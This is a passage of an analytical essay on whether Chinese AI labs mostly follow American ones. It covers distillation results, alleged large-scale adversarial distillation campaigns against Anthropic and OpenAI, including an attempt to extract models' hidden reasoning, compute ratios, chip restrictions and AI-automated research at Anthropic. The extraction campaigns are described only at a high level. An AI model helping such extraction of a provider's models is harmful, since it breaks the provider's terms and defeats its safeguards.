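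The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek's experiments with its own R1. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from R1, about 4 billion tokens in all, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Epoch AI reports these scores, where AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
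| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI compared the distilled models with the compute that ordinary training would have needed to reach the same scores. On GPQA, distillation reduced the compute needed severalfold compared with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. On MATH, the reduction was a factor of a hundred or more. Epoch AI found the difference suspicious because a technique that transfers general ability should help by similar amounts on both. The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half of it on GPQA and AIME.

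The teacher and student models in these experiments were all Chinese. The results show that the technique works, but not how much any Chinese lab has learned from an American model.

Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

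OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones, are another example. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI thinks the mini models may have several times fewer parameters, judging by how fast they run. But the mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge.

These cases measure savings in different things (pretraining compute, tokens and parameters), and there is no agreed way to convert one into another. Epoch AI concludes from them only that distillation can probably reduce the compute a lab needs by several times across a broad range of skills. It doubts that the reduction reaches ten times, so a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute would still be behind.

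The limits of distillation make it plausible that Chinese labs mostly follow. A student model that is too small can't store all of its teacher's knowledge, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in ordinary use. Leading labs can withhold their best models or offer them only to selected customers. A lab that wants a model to reason well in many settings will probably still need to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

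### What American companies allege and what others have checked

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that OpenAI itself offers tools that let customers distil its models. The dispute is about "adversarial" distillation, which a rival does without permission.

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026, attributing more than 16 million interactions from over 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had "judged" these interactions to be distillation attempts. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the interactions and concentrated on multi-step coding tasks.

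The accusations made in September were much larger. Anthropic said that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. 80,000 Hours reports that Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them. Three US agencies made their own accusations the same month. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

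The rise from 16 million to 180 million doesn't show that distillation increased tenfold, because Anthropic may have become better at finding it and the two disclosures cover different companies. A count of messages also doesn't show how many were useful for training. MiniMax's exchanges could have supplied about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used in the R1 experiments, if each contained around 10,000 tokens. Nathan Lambert, who suggested that figure, thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. But in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* he called the impact of the alleged February campaigns very mixed, and said it was hard to know how much other use of the models had gone untracked.

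Chinese companies and officials have disputed the charges or ignored them. In July, before Anthropic's September report, Moonshot told the newspaper National Business Daily that Kimi K3's improvements came from original changes to its architecture, and denied that distillation explained them. But a company can design a better architecture and also train it partly on a rival's answers. Beijing threatened "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The Chinese scholar Xiao was more concerned with the political effects, arguing in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that beliefs about how China acquires its AI were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

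Some support for the accusations comes from inside the Chinese industry. A former ByteDance researcher, cited by AI Under Heaven, said that shortages of chips and good data had led some labs to distil from Claude, Anthropic's model, "just to be fast". ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned the company's AI division from distilling anyone else's models. One news report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost instead paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to overtake.

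Outsiders have checked much less than the companies have alleged. They can compare models' writing, and that of Chinese models measurably resembles that of American ones. Some analysts look for words and phrases that a model uses unusually often, then build a family tree of models from the overlaps. One such tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give this method. Chinese models also sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Either pattern could arise partly from ordinary web pages, which now contain a lot of text from American chatbots.

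There is good public evidence that distillation works, and some that Chinese models have learned from American text. The evidence about who was behind the accounts comes mainly from statements by the companies and agencies. Nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how much worse their models would be without this data. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before adopting new restrictions.

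Chan told Congress that distillation improves models only so much and does not fully explain China's progress, since American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers. Some companies probably rely on it more than others. The newsletter Interconnected argued that independent Chinese labs need distillation more than the technology giants, which have plenty of data from their own products. It also noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the giants doing it. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of distillation, which weakens that evidence, though Alibaba may still need the data less than a startup does.

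### How far behind Chinese labs would be without drafting

A December 2026 ChinaTalk article uses the broader term "drafting". Its examples of what a follower can buy cheaply by waiting include datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with a way of scoring the results).

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, draw the line in a different place. They separate what Chinese labs get from domestic compute, talent and data from everything they get from the US. The American part includes smuggled chips and the help that researchers get from using American models in their work, as well as distillation. Hardware could be a large part of it. American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. But a lab can depend on American chips and still have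 its own ideas, so this wider kind of dependence is weaker evidence that Chinese labs follow in research.

ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese labs are 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind if they could not distill American models. It combines two pieces of work. Epoch AI compares public release dates and finds an average lag of about seven months. The Institute for Progress estimates, based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that 16 times as much compute should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It also estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. Adding 6.5 months to the observed lag of seven gives 13.5, close to the 13 months predicted from compute alone.

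These figures imply a simple exchange rate. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. The 6.5 months from distillation are then worth two doublings, or a fourfold increase in compute. This matches 80,000 Hours' description of the same estimate, which is that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. As a formula:

lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio ÷ saving from distillation)

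If the leaders have 16 times as much compute and distillation saves a factor of four, the lag is 6.5 months. This estimate is fairly sensitive to both numbers. If distillation saved only a factor of three, the lag would be about 8 months, and if it saved a factor of six (the upper limit from Olmo 3), about 4.6 months. If the leaders had only ten times as much compute, the lag without distillation would be about 11 months instead of 13.

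The Institute for Progress's estimate of a fourfold saving agrees with Epoch AI's "several-fold", but this is weak confirmation because both estimates rely partly on DeepSeek's R1 experiments. None of those experiments involved an American teacher model and a Chinese student model.

The estimate also assumes that each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, and that the relationship between compute and capability would hold without drafting. The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. A lab cut off from American methods as well as American outputs might do worse than its compute suggests, because the historical relationship comes from a period when ideas moved freely. But labs that could no longer distil would put more effort into their own data and reinforcement learning, and would recover part of the loss.

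ChinaTalk's author suspects that the true figures are somewhat higher. Release dates understate the American lead if OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models internal for months while Chinese labs rush theirs out, and the author would add two months for this. That would put Chinese labs about nine months behind now, and more than 15 months behind without distillation. The 6.5-month figure also covers only distillation, not the other ways Chinese labs benefit from following American ones.

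Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington organisation, gives an estimate that is similar in proportion but smaller in months. He estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times puts the current gap at three to six months, so his estimate would imply a lag of up to about six to twelve months. By both estimates, the lag without distillation would grow by about its present length. If they are right, Chinese labs would also slow down if the leading labs did.

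The estimate shows that far more help flows from the US to China than one would expect from the models alone, given the chip shortage. But none of this directly measures how much Chinese labs speed up American ones. A lab could owe half its position to distillation and still publish a method its rivals find useful, as DeepSeek did with multi-head latent attention.

### What the compute ratios count

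The drafting estimate depends on a ratio of 16 to 1, but other published ratios range from about 10 to 1 up to 50 to 1. Some cover particular companies and others cover whole countries. Some measure money, while others measure the chips available or the chips each country can make.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10^24, about one-sixteenth as many. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking three months after GPT-5, and it scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

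| Ratio | What it compares | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 to 1 | Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 and that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined | Epoch AI |
| About 11 to 1 | A forecast of compute available to the US and to China's AI sector, if the US tightens its restrictions | Anthropic, citing a study |
| About 16 to 1 | Compute available to the top American labs and to Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad | ChinaTalk, citing the Institute for Progress |
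| About 16 to 1 | AI computing power in the US and in China | 80,000 Hours |
| About 16 to 1 | Training compute of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Epoch AI |
| About 25 to 1 | Computing power of the chips Nvidia and Huawei produce in 2026 | Anthropic |
| About 50 to 1 | AI computing power that the US and China manufacture | 80,000 Hours |

The 10 to 1 figure overstates some gaps and understates others. It leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which are much bigger than MiniMax and Zhipu, and it uses Anthropic as the American example, although OpenAI spent more. Comparing the largest company on each side could therefore give quite a different result.

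The 11 to 1 forecast assumes tighter restrictions, which should increase the American advantage, yet it is smaller than the 16 to 1 estimate of the present gap. The two ratios clearly measure different things, so they don't show a trend. The scope of the 16 to 1 ratio is also uncertain, because ChinaTalk applies it to leading labs and 80,000 Hours applies it to entire countries. The ratio between labs is the relevant one for the drafting estimate.

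Manufacturing ratios are much higher because they exclude the American chips that Chinese companies buy or rent. They better show what China would have left if it lost access to those chips. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic, Huawei's output is expected to fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, which would double the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's.

National shares of compute are less informative. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that puts the US share of the global total at about 74%. That share includes compute owned by companies that do not train frontier models, and the remaining 26% is split among all other countries. Even if China held all of that 26%, the US would have nearly three times as much, so the figure gives only a lower bound on the American advantage over China.

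All of these are larger than Greenblatt's factor of three, but he was comparing Chinese companies with themselves in a world without export controls. Even without those controls, they would have had less money than their American rivals, and probably fewer chips.

### The restrictions of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American companies made distillation harder and the US government restricted rented chips. If Chinese labs mostly follow, these measures should slow them down a good deal.

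Judging by the companies' own figures, their defences seem to have had an immediate effect. Anthropic says early evidence shows distillers collecting 90% to 99% less data, although it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But the defences might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue, which it could otherwise have spent on compute. Distillation may therefore slow the leaders slightly, even though it does not make their own models worse.

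The US government's licence rule for rented chips has been in force since 19 November. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said in guidance of 1 December that some operators already providing such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and that it would decide case by case. The new rules also require licences to supply advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the Ukrainian outlet Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ*.

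A Reuters report of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, gave the first account of delays. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month. An unnamed source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the source thought new limits on computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters.

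The timing supports the source's account. The chip rule took effect in the month Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, and existing suppliers had until February to get a licence, so the rule can't explain much of the delay before then. But one unnamed person's account is weak evidence, and models run late for many reasons. GLM-5.5 is also very large, with roughly 3 trillion parameters.

That same week Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, Zhipu will have made up for some of the difference in size with a better method, a kind of innovation that should be rare if Chinese labs mostly follow.

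Moonshot is more exposed to the chip rule because it rents its training compute, mostly from overseas providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap between releases to grow from six months to 12 or longer if it loses all its overseas compute, because capacity in China could not replace it. The person estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Both forecasts assume a complete cutoff, but case-by-case licensing may leave Moonshot with some access.

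The two kinds of restriction should affect different stages of development. Chan told VOA that defences against distillation would affect some labs sooner, because those labs use distilled data in post-training to improve existing models between major releases. Limits on rented computing would do more damage to the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. A lab could therefore miss a minor update first and a major release later.

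Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. ChinaTalk expects a much longer lag of 13–14 months without any drafting. The difference is reasonable if the defences are imperfect and other kinds of drafting continue.

Much will depend on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, which train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build training systems around its Ascend processors. China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to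 the performance of leading Western developers.

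## The case that automated research makes outside human ideas irrelevant

In both arguments so far, people do the research and chips limit how much they can test. Some forecasters expect AI systems to produce most of a leading lab's research soon. They argue that papers by a few hundred people elsewhere will then be a small part of what the lab learns in a year. The amount of research done will depend mainly on compute, because chips will run the AI researchers as well as their experiments. If the forecasters are right, it won't matter much to the leaders whether Chinese labs publish.

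### Who makes the argument

An early version of this argument comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models …*, a forum post about AI forecasts, quotes his claim that almost all progress on frontier methods happens inside the labs, that "academia is surprisingly irrelevant", and that the leading labs have stopped publishing their advances. He therefore expected the gaps between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models to grow. His reasons in this passage are secrecy and money, not automation. The post objects that the gap seemed to be closing, since Epoch AI estimated at the time that open models were only about a year behind the best closed ones.

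In AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI agents to help build the next. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, including the time experiments take. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and about 3 a year later. OpenBrain's Chinese rival has less compute and weaker models, so AI speeds up its research less, and it falls behind on methods.

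The forum post criticised the AI 2027 scenario for barely mentioning open models. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that a year is already a long time in AI, and that being a year behind during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly build better successors, "means irrelevance". By the time an open model came out a year late, far stronger systems would already be in use in the economy and the military. When the critic asked for evidence, Kokotajlo said the claim depended on how fast progress accelerates and cited AI 2027's own research. He had no survey of expert opinion and would not have trusted one, because he thought hardly anyone had considered the subject seriously.

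Kokotajlo was talking about what a late model could do, not whether other labs could learn from the lab that built it. A lab can trail in overall capability and still be the first to find a particular method, as DeepSeek apparently was with multi-head latent attention.

In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that as frontier models do more AI research themselves, an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage". It repeated the point to investors in its IPO filing, which, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, describes a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps build the next. Anthropic had reasons to make this case both times, since it wants tighter export controls and was preparing to sell shares.

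Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion more tentatively. Frontier companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research, so the capability gap could widen even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch thought the gains from doing this were noticeable at most, but expected them to become much larger within a few years.

### A fivefold increase in internal research

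In the invented example, a lab makes 100 units of progress a year, 90 from its own work and 10 that depend on outside ideas. Suppose AI raises the lab's internal output fivefold, to 450 units, while outside ideas still supply 10. The outside share then falls from 10% to 2.2%. Losing all outside ideas would delay a year's progress by about 8 days, compared with about 40 before. If a third of the outside ideas came from China, losing only those would cause a delay of less than three days.

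The 10 units contain as much knowledge as they did before. They matter less only because the lab can make up for them faster.

The result also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that AI helps the lab do its own research but doesn't help it use anyone else's. If AI multiplies internal output by *m* and the benefit from outside ideas by *k*, then:

months needed without outside ideas = 12 × (1 + *k* ÷ 9*m*)

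Only the ratio of *k* to *m* matters, so if AI also extracts five times as much from published work, nothing changes from the original example.

| Case | Internal units | Outside units | Outside share | Months needed without outside ideas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before automation | 90 | 10 | 10% | 13.3 |
| Internal output × 5 | 450 | 10 | 2.2% | 12.3 |
| Internal × 5, outside × 2 | 450 | 20 | 4.3% | 12.5 |
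| Both × 5 | 450 | 50 | 10% | 13.3 |

### Whether AI gets more out of published work

There are good reasons to expect *k* to rise. AI agents could read nearly all the papers in a field, write the code to test their ideas and run small trials, while human researchers can read only some of the papers and test very few of the ideas.

Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at this kind of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives a paper's code and data and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Rerunning someone else's code is much easier than adapting a method to a different and far larger model, so these scores don't measure how much more labs now learn from papers. But Anthropic calls reproducing results a prerequisite for original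 research, so models good enough to automate a lab's own research should also be good at using other people's.

A full fivefold gain still seems unlikely. A lab can adopt a given method only once, and its staff probably already notice the most promising papers. Much of what AI adds would come from the less promising ones.

Outside ideas also stay new for less time when internal research is faster. If an American lab needed another three months to find a method, working five times as fast would cut that to about 18 days, so a Chinese lab that published the method first would save it much less time. Both effects suggest that *k* will grow more slowly than *m*. The outside share of 4.3% in the third row of the table is therefore a more plausible result of a fivefold increase than 2.2% or 10%, though the twofold figure in that row is only a guess.

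### How far automation has gone

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 introduced an "R&D Automation Index" that estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

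Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude operated at the "collaborates" level or above in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Claude can count as leading a task on this scale even if a person chose it, although in ordinary speech leading research includes choosing the question. Anthropic also rated its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

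The share of research work that AI does can also differ from its share of the progress. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that go into AI research at a frontier company. A lab could automate most of these tasks and still depend on people for the few that determine what it discovers.

Figures about code are harder to interpret. Anthropic's filing says that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* warned that even when AI writes 90% of the code, engineers are probably much less than ten times as productive, and guessed that they are less than twice as productive. AI lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code, which raises AI's share of the code much more than it raises useful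 output.

#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better measure is how fast the models improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's main conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

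Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that were not yet public.

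METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 2 times, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast. This is well short of the fivefold increase in the example. Staff also told METR that AI was helping them more as an assistant than by working alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more.

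Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other labs' models. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow, and most of the tasks have answers that are easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so outsiders can't verify much of METR's reasoning.

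Earlier estimates were a little lower. In August, a public Anthropic report described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that a private version of the report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Brinsa writes for a consultancy's website, so this account needs some caution. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's document on the model's abilities and risks, gave an estimate of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

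We know much less about other companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, and says it is "making strong progress". This target doesn't show how much faster OpenAI works today.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much real research AI has automated. The paper proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than staff. These data would help, but testing the argument about outside ideas also requires an estimate of how much of a lab's progress depends on work done elsewhere, which none of these measures provides.

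### Experiments that still need chips

AI agents can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but training the test model may still take days or weeks. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take. If waiting for experiments takes up half of the time between having an idea and knowing whether it works, even infinitely fast agents can only double the pace. Other steps can also limit the pace. The Decoder reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

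This may help explain a large discrepancy in METR's evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers and partly because individual productivity is not the same as company-wide progress. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. Even if the employees were right, the company's pace would merely have doubled if the work they sped up had previously taken about 55% of the total time and the rest had not changed.

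A good outside idea keeps much of its value in a lab with this kind of bottleneck. Suppose the lab has enough chips for 100 large test runs a year, and a Chinese report makes five of them unnecessary. This frees 5% of the lab's testing capacity, whether the lab's agents have proposed 200 ideas or 20,000. The more untested ideas a lab has, the more it needs evidence about which are worth testing. Lambert calls this benefit "de-risking", and automating the coding doesn't remove it.

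METR's findings count somewhat against this objection. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, including in compute for experiments, that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted the supporting analysis. And a lab can keep progressing without running every experiment it wants, so published results could still save it time.

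The objection also partly weakens the view that Chinese publications help the leaders, because Chinese labs are even shorter of chips for experiments than the leaders are.

### Breakthroughs from elsewhere

Averages may understate the value of outside research if most of that value comes from rare breakthroughs. One commenter on the forum post asked forecasters to consider a world in which "one good paper" makes it obvious how to turn a medium-sized model into a weak form of artificial general intelligence. The commenter's example was reasoning, which even independent researchers could copy cheaply. DeepScaleR, a small model with 1.8 billion parameters, became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics after about $4,500 of additional training.

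The example shows that a breakthrough can spread quickly, but it doesn't support this objection, because reasoning models spread from a company with plenty of compute. The other major inventions that Epoch AI lists also came from such companies, though a few cases can't rule out an important exception.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that once every 20 years someone outside the leading labs publishes an idea worth 100 units, or a year of progress at the old pace. That averages only 5 units a year. But even if a lab's internal output had risen fivefold to 450 units, and it still got 10 units from ordinary publications, the idea would supply 100 of the lab's 560 units that year, or 18%.

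An automated lab might have found the idea itself if its agents had explored widely enough. So far, though, most of the measured acceleration is on well-specified tasks, which do not include looking for a new approach to AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". As long as that is true, people will supply many of the best ideas, and some of those people will work outside that lab.

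### Automated research in Chinese labs

The example with 450 internal units also assumes that only the leader automates its research. Chinese labs can run AI agents too, including agents built on their own open-weight models. If automation raised the useful output of all outside labs fivefold and they published as freely as before, the outside share would return to 10%. Outside ideas would then still matter, even though those from humans would matter little.

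Chinese labs would probably gain less than this, because they have fewer chips to run agents on. Greenblatt's guesses about the value of compute implied that Chinese labs might produce 13% to 23% of the two countries' findings. That calculation was based on both countries having the same number of researchers. Under full automation, the researchers are agents running on chips, so a lab with a sixteenth of the compute has a sixteenth of the workforce.

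If findings rose in direct proportion to compute, a sixteenfold advantage would leave the Chinese share at 1 ÷ 17, or about 6%. But doubling the number of agents and experiments may produce far fewer than twice as many useful findings, because many of them will pursue the same ideas. If findings rose only with the square root of compute, the same advantage would yield four times as many, and the Chinese share would be 20%. The share therefore depends heavily on the returns to extra compute, which are hard to estimate from outside. If Chinese agents ran on weaker models, the share would be lower in either case.

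Chinese labs would also have to keep publishing. Automation may make this less likely, because methods that speed up a lab's own research are especially valuable to keep secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish cited commercial sensitivity and the danger of handing others a roadmap. A Chinese lab in the same position could easily make the same choice, and Alibaba has already withheld the design of its best model.

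Anthropic's caution is also some evidence against the claim that outside ideas are becoming irrelevant. Anthropic makes heavy use of automated research, yet still believes that its knowledge could speed up its competitors. But that belief is about what rivals can learn from a leader. Anthropic could also believe that it has little to learn from DeepSeek.

### The outside share now and under fuller automation

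METR's estimate gives a rough idea of how far the argument already holds. If a lab's total progress has doubled from 100 units a year to 200, and outside ideas still supply 10, the outside share is now 5%. Losing those ideas would delay a year's progress by about 19 days. If a third of them came from China, losing that third would delay the lab by about six days, compared with just under two weeks before automation. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the outside share would be between 7.7% and 3.3%.

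So automation may already have halved the importance of outside ideas at Anthropic, if the company has not also become better at using them. That would not make them irrelevant, especially at other American labs if those have automated less. The original 10% was invented, so the calculation shows only how much the share might have fallen.

Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, quoted by thezvi, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing almost all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation relies on a few months of self-rated figures and could fail if the remaining tasks are harder to automate. But outside ideas can lose importance before a lab's research is fully automated. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of research accelerating substantially before AI takes it over completely.

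If the benefit from outside ideas stayed the same, internal output would have to grow more than elevenfold for the outside share to fall below 1%. Losing those ideas would then delay the leader by less than four days a year. If the lab also learned to get twice as much from other people's work, internal output would have to grow 22-fold. Fuller automation could plausibly produce such increases, but only if the supply of chips for experiments did not hold research back first.

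## The case that competition matters more than ideas

Competition from Chinese labs could slow the American leaders down or speed them up, even if automated research made outside ideas unimportant. Cheap Chinese models may take revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving them less to spend on compute. But a close rival may also push the American labs to release models sooner, and make governments less willing to regulate them.

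Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, argued after the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 that open models slow the industry down. News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him calling them "decelerationist" because they "deter AI capex" (investment in things like chips and data centres). OpenAI sells closed models. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* (2026) reports that Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called Ball's claim a stupid thing to say.

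### How much business cheap models take

Moonshot charged developers $3 per million tokens that Kimi K3 read and $15 per million that it wrote. A job that required reading a million tokens and writing 100,000 would cost $4.50. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. At that discount, the same job would cost about $7.50 with Opus.

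Other Chinese models had already attracted many developers. In the week K3 appeared, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* also quotes Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, as saying that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. One investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

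Token counts exaggerate how much spending shifts to cheap models, because customers use them for bulk work. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13% in April 2026 to over half in August. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending on the platform, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and all other developers, open and closed, shared the rest. Developers on Vercel and OpenRouter can switch models easily, so they may not be typical customers. In May, Anthropic claimed that large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed ones.

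Moonshot itself was earning little compared with Anthropic. Its annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June, according to a Bloomberg report cited by NDTV. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, comes to about $46 billion, roughly 150 times as much. This comparison leaves out the business that goes to other companies hosting Moonshot's models and any discounts that American labs offer to keep their customers.

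American labs cut prices. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July and Anthropic cut Opus prices by 20% in September. Chinese competition may have contributed, but Anthropic also had to respond to OpenAI. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro still cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Revenue and compute spending in 2026

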